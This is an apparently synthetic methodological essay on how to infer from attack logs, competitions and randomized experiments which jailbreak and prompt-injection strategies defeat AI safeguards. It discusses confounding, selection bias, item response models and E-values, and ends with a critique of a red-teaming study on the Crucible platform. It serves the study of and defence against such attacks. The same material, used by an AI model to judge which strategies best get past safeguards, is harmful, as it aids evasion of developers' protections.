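# Observational and randomized studies of what makes AI safeguards fail

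## The causal question and the two ways of answering it

A safeguard is anything a developer puts in place to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests or write rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Many also run classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. People do get past all of these safeguards, which is usually called jailbreaking, and there are two broad ways to study why they succeed. An observational study uses an attack log, a record of attempts in which the attackers chose their own methods. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign the method an attacker uses or the safeguard the attacker faces.

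The choice of study design matters when someone has to act on a success rate. Suppose a lab sorts a month of logged attacks by strategy, the general way an attacker tries to get past a safeguard, rather than by topic, the harmful thing the attacker wants. Role-play worked in 20% of sessions, and obfuscation, which disguises the wording of a request, worked in 10%. The safety team has time to retrain the model against only one of them. Role-play is the right choice if it is what got those attackers through. But the people who favour role-play may be better attackers, or may want things that are easier to get. In that case, they will switch to another method next month, and the success rate may hardly change.

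A real log can leave both explanations open. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack a small Italian-English language model, then calculated how often each type of attack succeeded across the resulting 1,364 conversations. The organisers set the tasks, which ranged from eliciting gender bias to extracting a hidden word, but the students chose the strategies and often combined several in one conversation. The students and tasks behind one strategy's success rate may therefore differ from those behind another's.

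### Attempts, sessions and successes

An attempt is one input from the attacker and the system's response to it. A session is the series of attempts, whether one or many, that one attacker makes at one goal. A success is a response that a judge, either a person or another model, accepts as the harmful help the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, sessions, or goals, and these denominators can give very different rates.

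In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and web pages. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, but still broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The contrast is even starker in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), where about 1.8 million attempts yielded some 62,000 successes, around 3.4%, yet every model in the competition failed at least once on every target behaviour.

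The choice of unit can also reverse the ranking of two strategies. For example, role-play might succeed in five of ten sessions, with 100 attempts in total, while obfuscation succeeds in two of ten, with 20 attempts in total. Role-play then has the higher success rate per session (50% versus 20%), but obfuscation has the higher rate per attempt (10% versus 5%). Researchers therefore have to specify the estimand (the exact quantity they want to measure), including its unit, before they collect data.

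### Where the logs come from

Live traffic is the most natural source because it shows what users actually do. It is also the messiest, because someone first has to find the attacks among many ordinary conversations. The attacks may not stand out, since *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that real-world jailbreaks are not significantly more complex than other chats.

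Bug bounties pay outsiders for successful attacks. In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave 183 participants ten forbidden queries and let them use any technique. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and an attack counted only if the model answered all ten queries in detail. Anthropic now runs a standing bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a single technique that works across a wide range of requests). Participants agree that the company may keep their data for safety research. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned a similar scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

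Competitions produce far bigger logs in less time. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants generated more than 300,000 chat interactions in about a week. The first person to pass all eight levels earned $10,000, and the first to do so with one universal jailbreak earned $20,000. Someone pursuing the larger prize has a reason to stick with one strategy through all eight levels, even if it isn't the best one for each, so the prize rules affect which strategies appear in the log.

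Hired testers, or red-teamers, follow instructions that also affect their results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations with 45 sets of instructions for automated testers. Changing the instructions changed both the attacks the testers produced and the harms those attacks exposed. A strategy may therefore be common in a red-teaming log because the instructions suggested it.

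### Two possible results, one of them visible

Suppose one attacker works on one topic in a single afternoon session. Let Y(A) be the result if the attacker uses role-play, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let Y(B) be the result if the same attacker uses obfuscation in that session instead. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of choosing role-play over obfuscation in this session is Y(A) − Y(B). But the attacker uses only one of the two techniques. If it is role-play, the log contains Y(A), and Y(B) is never observed. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a term from the statistician Paul Holland.

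Having the same attacker try both conditions, one after the other, recovers the effect for that individual only under strong assumptions, as Hernán and Robins (2020) show in *Causal Inference*. One assumption is that nothing carries over from the first try to the second, which is hard to believe of someone who has just spent an hour learning how a model refuses.

So researchers settle for an average over many sessions:

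E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)]

This is the success rate if every session had used role-play, minus the success rate if every session had used obfuscation. The same sessions appear on both sides. What the lab can read off its log is something else:

E[Y | A] − E[Y | B]

This compares the success rate in sessions that used role-play with the rate in a different set of sessions that used obfuscation.

Hernán and Robins illustrate the gap with an invented population of 20 patients, specifying whether each would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone received a transplant and ten if no one did, so the average effect is zero. But seven of the 13 patients who received a transplant died, compared with three of the seven who did not, which makes transplants look harmful. This difference could arise if sicker patients were more likely to receive transplants. The raw comparison can also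 have the opposite sign from the true effect. In another of their examples, aspirin halves the risk of death, but doctors give it mainly to high-risk patients. People on aspirin therefore die 50% more often than people off it, and a doctor who took this difference as the drug's effect would withhold a drug that works.

A little algebra shows where the error sits. The observed difference splits into two parts:

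E[Y | A] − E[Y | B] = (E[Y(A) | A] − E[Y(B) | A]) + (E[Y(B) | A] − E[Y(B) | B])

The left-hand bracket is the effect of role-play in the sessions that used it. The right-hand bracket is the head start, meaning how much more often those sessions would have succeeded than the others if everybody had used obfuscation. The lab's log would look the same whether its ten-point gap were entirely effect or entirely head start.

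### What random assignment changes

If a coin flip decides the strategy for each session, the session's two potential outcomes do not depend on how the coin lands. The role-play and obfuscation groups are therefore each a random draw from all sessions. Neither group has an expected head start, so the expected difference between their outcomes is the average effect. Hernán and Robins call this comparability of the groups exchangeability. They illustrate it with research assistants who misread the instructions and treat the wrong group, which leaves the expected results unchanged.

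Athey and Imbens prove the point by treating every potential outcome as fixed and only the assignment as random. The difference between the two group averages then equals the true average effect plus an error term that averages zero over all possible assignments. In any one experiment the error will not be exactly zero, because chance may put a few more strong attackers in one group, but the lab can estimate how large it is likely to be. With 200 sessions per strategy and success rates of 20% and 10%, their standard formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly 3 to 17 points. More sessions shrink that interval, but they don't remove the head start in a log, so even ten million logged sessions may give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

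Randomization also has limits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that it does not guarantee a well-defined treatment, and "role-play" covers many different prompts. Two labs could both randomize role-play, write different prompts for it, and correctly find different effects. Another problem is interference, where one participant's assignment affects another's result, as happens when attackers swap tips. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks that try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, handles interference by letting each outcome depend on the full list of assignments. This avoids assuming that interference is absent, but it makes effects much harder to estimate. Finally, the people who agree to take part in an experiment may not resemble the attackers a lab worries about.

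During a randomized trial of an AI system, the developer may update the model, a problem that drug trials mostly don't have. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI access changes human performance, and they list model updates among the main problems for randomized trials. They still consider ordinary red-teaming the weaker source of causal estimates, because it often lacks the controlled structure those estimates need.

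### What a log would need

A log can substitute for an experiment if three conditions hold, which Hernán and Robins describe as "often heroic". First, the strategies being compared must be definite enough that a lab could in principle assign them. Second, every type of session in the log must have had some chance of using each strategy. If nobody ever tried obfuscation on a certain topic, the log cannot show what it would have done there. Third, among sessions that look alike on everything the lab recorded, the choice of strategy must be unrelated to the session's chance of success under any given strategy.

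Under these assumptions, adjustment works. The analyst computes the difference between strategies within each group of similar sessions, then averages the differences, weighting each group by its share of all sessions. Analysts can check that both strategies occur in every group by counting sessions, but they can't check from the log whether the sessions compared within a group are alike on variables it didn't record. Recording more variables makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't test it. Attacker skill is the obvious worry, since few logs measure it well.

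### Four questions that need different evidence

Much of the confusion about attack data comes from asking one dataset to answer several questions.

One verified success is enough to show that a given attack exists, without a control group. Bounties work well for finding attacks because they let clever people pursue their own hunches, which random assignment would mostly hinder.

Measuring how common attacks are requires data on the population of users, from live traffic or a survey. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, about a quarter of the chatbot users in the sample. Many wanted to explore boundaries, have fun, or get information the chatbot had refused them. A competition cannot measure how common attacks are. Dziemian and colleagues state that their rates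 are not real-world attack frequencies, partly because their attackers could see far more of the agent's situation than a real attacker normally would.

Lab experiments are designed from the start to find which strategy causes failure. Their estimand is E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)], the difference in expected outcomes between strategies A and B, for a stated safeguard and a stated population of attackers and topics.

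The question of which safeguard reduces failure has a different estimand, which is the success rate of a stated set of attacks with one safeguard minus their success rate with another. Anthropic reports such a comparison, in which jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with its first generation of classifiers. The study of in-the-wild conversations also draws a conclusion about safeguards, because toxic responses fell with newer models while users' attempts held steady. This evidence is suggestive, but a new model differs from the old one in many ways besides its safeguards, and its users may differ too.

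A lab can therefore randomize the safeguards, the attack strategies, or both. If it randomly assigns each incoming session one of two classifiers, it can fairly compare the classifiers against whatever attackers choose to do. But the attackers still choose their own strategies, so comparing strategies across those sessions is an observational study, even though the data came from an experiment. If the lab randomly assigns strategies instead, it learns which strategy works better against the safeguards in place at the time. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the model each participant saw first was effectively random, but participants could switch models freely and always chose their own attacks, so the competition fell short of both designs.

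The lab with the 20% and 10% figures may well need both experiments. Assigning strategies would show whether role-play really is the weak point. To learn whether retraining against role-play would lower the overall success rate, the lab would need a randomized comparison of the old model and the retrained one, because attackers who find that role-play no longer works can switch to something else.

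## How attacker skill and topic choice distort logs

Suppose a log contains 2,000 attempts, half by experts and half by novices. Experts use strategy A 80% of the time, and novices use it 20% of the time. Both groups do slightly better with strategy B.

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 320 of 800 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Novices | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
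| Everyone | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

Strategy B is five points better than A for everyone, but a lab that looked only at the bottom row would think A was better by 13 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If a coin flip had picked the strategy for each attempt, experts would have made about half of the attempts with each strategy, and the expected success rates would have been 25% for A and 30% for B.

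The 13-point gap combines the effect of using A instead of B with a difference between the two groups of attackers. If the attackers who used A had used B instead, they would have succeeded 39% of the time (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15%), which is 18 points more often than the attackers who did use B (21%). They actually succeeded 34% of the time, so using A lowered their success rate by five points.

Experts may favor A because they learned it when it worked better or because it takes less effort. There is also some evidence that the skills linked to success would steer people towards particular strategies. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), where language models played the attackers, success correlated more strongly with the attackers' abilities in social science and psychology than in science and mathematics. If the same is true of people, good persuaders will succeed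 more often and will probably also choose persuasion more often.

### Easier topics

Topic choice can produce a gap between two strategies that work equally well. Suppose attackers succeed in 50% of attempts on easy topics and 5% on hard ones, whatever strategy they use. Easy topics make up 70% of the attempts with A and 30% of the attempts with B. The success rates are then:

A: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%

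B: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%

A lab that retrained its model against A because of this gap would gain no more than if it had picked B.

Attackers can also save a strategy for hard targets, which makes the strategy look less effective than it is. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that users of Crucible, a platform of AI hacking challenges, had more reason to automate their attacks on hard challenges.

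Benchmarks have a similar problem when their contents change between releases. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, warns against reading the drop as a safety improvement, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators all differ between the two releases.

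### Both at once

In a hypothetical log with both problems, a novice using A on a hard topic succeeds 5% of the time. An expert attacker adds 30 points, an easy topic adds 45, and using B adds five. As before, experts make 80% of the attempts with A and 20% of those with B, so the difference in skill raises A's success rate by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points relative to B's. If easy topics make up 70% of A's attempts and 30% of B's, topic choice adds another 0.4 × 45 = 18 points. A's overall success rate is then 60.5% and B's is 29.5%, a gap of 31 points in A's favor, although B is five points better for every attacker on every topic.

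But experts may prefer hard topics, perhaps because those carry the prize money. If easy topics make up 30% of A's attempts and 70% of B's, the two biases cancel. A succeeds in 42.5% of attempts and B in 47.5%, so the raw log happens to show exactly the true difference of 5 points. An analyst with a record of skill but not of topic might adjust for skill alone, which would remove one bias and leave the other. If the topic shares were the same for experts and novices, B would then appear to be 23 points better. Adjusting for a real confounder can therefore make an estimate worse, and the analyst could not tell this from the log.

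### Stopping, switching and copying

Real attackers work in sessions, where the result of one attempt determines whether they try again and what they try. These examples leave that out by treating attempts as separate events.

Most attackers stop once they succeed, so strong attackers add few attempts to the log while weak ones keep adding failures. Suppose half of a strategy's users succeed in 50% of their attempts and the other half in 5%, and everyone stops after a success or after ten attempts. The success rate is 27.5% for first attempts, about 14% for all attempts and about 70% for sessions. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Averaging the success rates of individual sessions is misleading, because a session that succeeds on the first attempt scores 100% and counts as much as a long one. Attackers with a steady 10% chance per attempt who continue until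 they succeed will average about 26% on that measure.

Persistence matters even when all attackers are equally skilled. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes five attempts gets through about 10% of the time, and one who makes 50 gets through about 64% of the time. Any strategy that persistent attackers favour will therefore look effective when success is measured per session. A few persistent attackers can also make a large share of the attempts. One Crucible user made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts that Mulla and colleagues analysed.

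Whether a lab should adjust for persistence depends on which effect it wants to estimate. If stubborn people happen to prefer role-play, their stubbornness is a confounder. But if role-play makes people keep trying, perhaps because the refusals are friendlier, the extra attempts are part of role-play's effect on sessions. A lab that wants to measure that effect would remove some of it by adjusting for the number of attempts.

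When attackers switch after a failure, whatever they try second looks less effective than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions, half on easy topics and half on hard ones, with the same 50% and 5% success rates as before. Everyone starts with A, which succeeds in 27.5% of sessions. The 725 attackers who failed then try B, but about two-thirds of them are working on hard topics, compared with half of the original group. B therefore succeeds in only 20.5% of its attempts, even though it works exactly as well as A. Comparing only first attempts would avoid this problem, but attackers still choose what to try first, so skill and topic can distort that comparison too.

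Attackers also copy each other. Once someone posts a method that works, other people use it on the same model and often on the same topic, and its success rate rises because they are repeating a known success. If the developer then blocks that method, the copies fail and the whole strategy looks weak. Copies also carry less information than their number suggests. If a log of n attempts consists of groups of m near-identical prompts, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the log is worth roughly this many independent attempts:

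n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 50 prompts each appear 20 times in a log, and outcomes for copies of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the copying would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Some analysts remove near-duplicates by keeping only the last prompt of each session. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) did this when comparing attack categories in an online game where players try to extract a password from a chatbot. But a session ends when the attacker succeeds, so this method keeps every successful prompt and drops every failed prompt that was followed by another attempt. In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers try strategy A, try strategy B if A fails, and then quit. Each strategy works 20% of the time. Twenty sessions end with A,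 all of them successfully. The other 80 end with B, and 16 of those succeed. The success rate among last prompts is therefore 100% for A and 20% for B.

Epidemiologists use the term collider bias for the distortion that arises when researchers select cases on something that both the cause and the outcome influence. Selection can also affect which attackers appear in a given part of a log. In the password game, players reached the harder defences only after beating an easier one, and Pfister and colleagues point out that this filter probably worked differently for different models.

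### Adjusting for recorded differences

Averaging the differences within groups of similar attempts, the adjustment described earlier, is known as standardization. For groups s (experts, say, or easy topics), the formula is:

Σ P(s) × (E[Y | A, s] − E[Y | B, s])

Here P(s) is the group's share of all attempts. In the skill example, the calculation is 0.5 × (40 − 45) + 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −5 points, which is the true effect. In the topic example, both differences are zero, so the average is too.

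The lab can also replace P(s) with the shares of each skill level it expects among the attackers it worries about. If 95% of them are novices, the expected success rates in the skill example fall to 11.5% for A and 16.5% for B. The difference stays at five points only because B's advantage in the example is the same for novices and experts. If B helped experts and hurt novices, the strategy with the higher expected success rate could depend on the shares the lab chose.

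The other standard method is inverse probability weighting, which leaves the attempts in one pool but counts unusual choices more heavily. Let e(s) be the probability that an attacker in group s chooses A. The estimated success rates, with n as the total number of attempts, are:

A: (1/n) × Σ Y / e(s), summed over attempts that used A

B: (1/n) × Σ Y / (1 − e(s)), summed over attempts that used B

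In the skill example, each expert success with A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 successes, and each novice success with A counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The total for A is 320 × 1.25 + 20 × 5 = 500 out of 2,000, or 25%. The total for B is 90 × 5 + 120 × 1.25 = 600, or 30%. Weighting is useful when attackers switch strategies, because the analyst can estimate the probability of each choice from everything earlier in the session, including failures.

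Even when every group has used every strategy, estimates can be unreliable if a group rarely used one of them. If only ten of the 1,000 novice attempts used A, each would have a weight of 100, and one lucky success would raise A's estimated rate by five points. If no novice ever used A, neither method gives an estimate. A regression model will still produce a number, but only by assuming that novices would respond to A as some other group did. Combinations with little or no data arise easily in practice. Three skill levels, ten topics, four models and six strategies make 720 combinations, so a log of 5,000 sessions averages about seven per combination and probably has none for many of them.

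The more serious requirement is that the lab measured skill accurately. Suppose the lab in the skill example labels 5% of experts as novices and 5% of novices as experts, regardless of which strategy they use. Standardizing over those labels gives a difference of about −0.2 points, so the two strategies look equally good. With 20% of the labels wrong, A appears about eight points better, and the adjustment removes only around a quarter of the 18-point head start. A lab that infers skill from a job title or a few earlier attempts is unlikely to do much better than this.

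Difficulty is also hard to measure. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested language models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompt configurations. For every model, question difficulty measured under one configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 means no measurement noise. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. A lab that rates topics by running one prompt once should therefore expect to remove only part of the bias from topic choice.

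### Comparing attackers with themselves

A lab that can't measure skill can compare each attacker's results with A to the same attacker's results with B, then average over attackers:

(1/N) × Σ (rate of attacker i with A − rate of attacker i with B)

N is the number of attackers who used both A and B. The subtraction cancels any attacker trait that stays the same, whether or not anyone recorded it. If each expert in the skill example made eight attempts with A and two with B, and each novice did the reverse, the expected answer would be −5 points, even without a measure of skill.

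Comparing strategies within the same person is a big advantage, but it controls only for what stays constant. Someone who uses A on easy topics and B on hard ones will show the full 45-point gap between A and B, even if the two strategies are equally effective. Attackers also learn during a session, which makes the strategies they try later look better. People who use only one strategy contribute nothing to the comparison, so the result describes only those who switch, and they may differ from everyone else.

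The comparison can be useless when attackers stop after succeeding. If they pursue one goal, start with A, and move to B only when A fails, then everyone who used both strategies failed with A. A's measured success rate will be zero however well it works. A lab should therefore use this method only where people attacked many separate goals, and should treat each goal as a fresh start.

### Separating hard prompts from weak models

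Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students may sit different versions of an exam. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. For safeguards, the "student" is usually a model, the "question" is a harmful prompt, and a safe response counts as correct. The simplest version is:

P(safe) = σ(θ − β)

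In an item response model, an AI model with robustness θ fails on a prompt of difficulty β with probability σ(β − θ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If two AI models both have a robustness of 1, the one tested on prompts of difficulty −1 will fail 12% of the time, and the one tested on prompts of difficulty 1 will fail 50% of the time. The item response model can still give both the same score if enough other AI models have been tested on both kinds of prompt. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, uses item response scores because 70% on an easy set of questions does not indicate the same ability as 70% on a hard one.

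Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a fuller version to separate weak models from hard prompts and hard languages. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, meaning models with particular sampling settings, and collected ten responses each time, for about 1.9 million in total. Their equation for configuration j, prompt i and language L is:

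P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The first bracket is the configuration's general robustness plus an adjustment for that language. The second adds the prompt's difficulty in English, the general difficulty of the language, and any extra difficulty that prompt has in that language. The multiplier α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates robust configurations from weak ones.

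The data alone can't determine all of these terms, because adding one to γ_L and subtracting one from every τ_iL in the same language leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the language terms to zero for English, chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages, and held τ close to zero for those prompts. They also assumed that most of the other τ values were small. They describe their way of choosing anchors as a heuristic, and that choice affects how much difficulty they attribute to a language as a whole and how much to particular prompts in it.

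Twenty-two of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok, failed most often in English, contrary to the usual expectation that safeguards fail most in languages with little training data. The equation also predicted held-out results, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response gets a lower predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a random fifth of the data, the full equation scored 0.939 and the best simple baseline 0.894. On a language left out of the fitting data, it scored 0.875, while baselines that relied on language fell to chance. But on a family of AI models left out of the data, a simple table of success rates by prompt and language scored 0.863 and the full equation 0.834. That makes sense, since the remaining data contain no direct evidence about the missing family's robustness.

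A single robustness score makes sense only if models that resist one kind of harmful prompt also tend to resist the others. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the strongest pattern in the responses with the second strongest. The ratio was 7.37 in their main dataset, well above their threshold of 3, but only 3.31 in a second dataset. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The need for extra factors is partly unsurprising, because their benchmarks also covered truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) is stronger evidence against a single score, because it looked only at HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and still found that three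 dimensions fit better than one.

Difficulty may not be a fixed property of a prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained the same way are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, and that changing the safety training data lowered average vulnerability on a set of prompts from 0.49 to 0.25. One check is to count how often a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on the same item. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calls this the model inversion rate and accepts response data only if it is 0.3 or lower.

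These studies had an easier job than someone with an attack log, because researchers chose the prompts and sent them to the models. To use the method on a log, an analyst would have to add terms for the attacker and the strategy:

P(success) = σ(attacker skill + topic ease + strategy effect − safeguard robustness)

A model that estimates each attacker's skill from their results across many attempts can correct for skill that nobody measured directly. It works only if the strategies used by attackers of different skill levels overlap. If every expert used only strategy A and every novice only strategy B, the model could attribute the whole gap in results to either skill or strategy and fit the data equally well. The model also assumes that attackers don't choose a strategy because they sense that it suits the particular topic, which good attackers probably do.

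### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Unrecorded differences can change a study's conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes earlier studies that assumed no hidden confounding and found that a heart catheter procedure increased deaths in intensive care. A later analysis, which allowed for any hidden confounding but relied on a different assumption, found that the procedure had no effect or reduced deaths.

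A lab can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain away a pattern in its logs. The idea goes back to a 1959 argument about smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer and that some inborn trait might cause both. Cornfield and colleagues answered that, to explain the association, such a trait would need to be linked to smoking and to cancer, each at least as strongly as smoking is linked to cancer (Leppälä, 2023, *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*).

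Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, sharpened this result. Let RR be the risk ratio, which here is A's success rate divided by B's. Suppose a hidden trait is at most X times as common among A's users as among B's, and multiplies the chance of success by at most Z. The trait can then inflate RR by a factor of no more than:

X × Z / (X + Z − 1)

If X and Z are equal, the smallest value that could produce the whole observed ratio is the solution of E² / (2E − 1) = RR, which is:

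E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, named this the E-value. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first.

In the skill example, RR is 34/21 = 1.62 and the E-value is 2.62. Experts are four times as common among A's attempts as among B's, and they succeed three to four times as often as novices, so skill could easily explain the gap. In the topic example, RR is 1.97 and the E-value is 3.36. Easy topics are only 2.3 times as common among A's attempts, which is less than the E-value, but attackers are ten times as likely to succeed on them. Together these differences can inflate the ratio by a factor of up to 2.06, which is enough to explain the observed 1.97. A lab therefore can't rule out a confounder just because one of its two links is weaker than the E-value.

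The E-value also needs to reflect sampling error. If a lab finds success rates of 20% and 10% for two strategies, RR is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. With 200 sessions per strategy, the 95% interval for RR starts at about 1.2, which has an E-value of only 1.7. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting both E-values, naming the likely hidden confounders, and comparing the E-value with the strength of confounders the study did measure. In attack logs, this comparison will often give little reassurance, for example when the E-value is 2 but experts succeed four times as often as novices.

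Regression software often reports odds ratios, which exaggerate the risk ratio when success is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends approximating the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio if the outcome occurs at least 15% of the time. This approximation is rough. In the skill example it gives 1.39, while the true risk ratio is 1.62, so it is better to calculate the risk ratio from the raw counts if a lab has them.

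The E-value covers only hidden confounding, but a log that keeps just the last prompt of each session also has selection bias. Smith and VanderWeele derived separate bounds for selection bias, and *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias in genetic and Mendelian randomisation* recommends them for studies that include only people who already have a disease. To use these bounds, an analyst has to specify how strongly some unrecorded factor affects both the outcome and the chance of entering the data. With an attack log, it is usually simpler to include the prompts that failed.

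## What studies of attack logs have found

Mulla and colleagues analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a platform of AI hacking challenges. The records covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, a language model has instructions to protect a secret, and the user tries to get it out. Users who wrote scripts to send their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who typed them by hand.

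These rates are percentages of pairs of one user and one challenge, however many attempts the user made. Users solved the challenge in 48.79% of pairs, although only 1.97% of attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues write that 5.2% of users automated their attempts, but that figure is the share of pairs, 347 out of about 6,627.

| Approach | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 123 (76.9%) |
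| Both automated and manual | 187 | 118 (63.1%) |
| Manual only | about 6,280 | about 2,992 (47.6%) |

Most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which are now several generations old, so the rates are not a reliable guide to current models. The comparison between methods could still hold if automation caused the difference.

### How the researchers identified automation

Crucible's logs don't record whether a person or a script sent a message, so the researchers inferred it. They divided each pair's attempts into sittings, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They labelled a sitting automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these labels for the less obvious cases. Its strongest predictor was the number of requests.

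Finally, two language models read the sittings that the classifier had marked as suspicious, and a sitting counted as automated if either model flagged it. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sittings and GPT-4o flagged 881, so they disagreed about at least 301. One automated sitting made the whole pair count as automated, even if the user had done everything else by hand. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sittings as automated.

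### How much of the gap automation explains

Users chose whether to automate, and their reasons could have widened or narrowed the 22-point gap in success rates between automated and manual users. Writing a script takes some programming skill, although Crucible supplies example code, and people who write one probably care more about winning. Both would widen the gap. But users had little reason to automate easy challenges, so more of the quick wins were manual, which would narrow it. Mulla and colleagues make this point about solving times. The median successful manual user needed 1.5 minutes and the median successful automated user 11.6, but this doesn't mean that manual attacks are faster on the same challenge.

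The choice of challenge is easier to check, because the study includes results for each one. If manual users had tried the same mix of challenges as automated users, and kept their own success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, which is almost exactly what they did solve. The mix therefore explains practically none of the gap. Automated users also had a higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges. These comparisons are the best evidence for the study's conclusion, and many log studies have nothing like them.

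The evidence is weaker than it appears, because some challenges had only one or two automated users. Two others account for about 38 of the 347 automated pairs, and none of the 21 or so manual users who tried them succeeded. Without those two, the adjusted gap falls from about 22 points to about 18.

A bigger problem is that the labels partly measure persistence. Someone who tried a challenge five times and stopped counts as a manual user who failed, even if they would never have put in the effort that a script requires. There were probably many such people, since the median user made 18 attempts in total. Counting them this way widens the gap. A script that succeeds within ten requests also counts as manual, which narrows the gap, but such scripts were probably much rarer than casual visitors.

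Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated sitting and 8.0 per manual one. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sittings, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated one is closer to 72, which is still nine times as high.

Some of this persistence comes from automation itself. In one challenge, a script succeeded on its 614th attempt, and Mulla and colleagues argue that a person would have given up after a few dozen. But stubborn people may also be more likely to write scripts. The rate limits that Mulla and colleagues recommend should help a lot if the number of attempts caused the extra successes, and much less if the people who wrote scripts were simply better attackers.

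The pairs that used both methods are hard to classify. If a user ran a script for an hour and then found the answer by hand, automation got the credit, which would widen the gap. But many of these users probably turned to a script because they were already stuck, which would narrow it. Counting these pairs as automated lowered the automated success rate from 76.9% to 69.5%. Counting them as manual instead would give success rates of 76.9% for automated attempts and 48.1% for manual ones, so the study used the comparison less favorable to automation.

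The user with 37,698 attempts has little effect on this comparison because each user can contribute at most 30 pairs. Even if this user had automated and solved every challenge, removing them would lower the automated success rate only to about 66.6%. In a per-attempt comparison, the same user could have changed the result.

### Whether skill could explain the rest

The ratio of the two success rates is 1.46, which has an E-value of about 2.3. To explain the whole gap, skill would have to be about 2.3 times as common among the automated pairs and make success about 2.3 times as likely. Allowing for sampling error lowers the E-value only to about 2.05, but this assumes the pairs are independent, and they are not fully independent because the same people appear in several of them.

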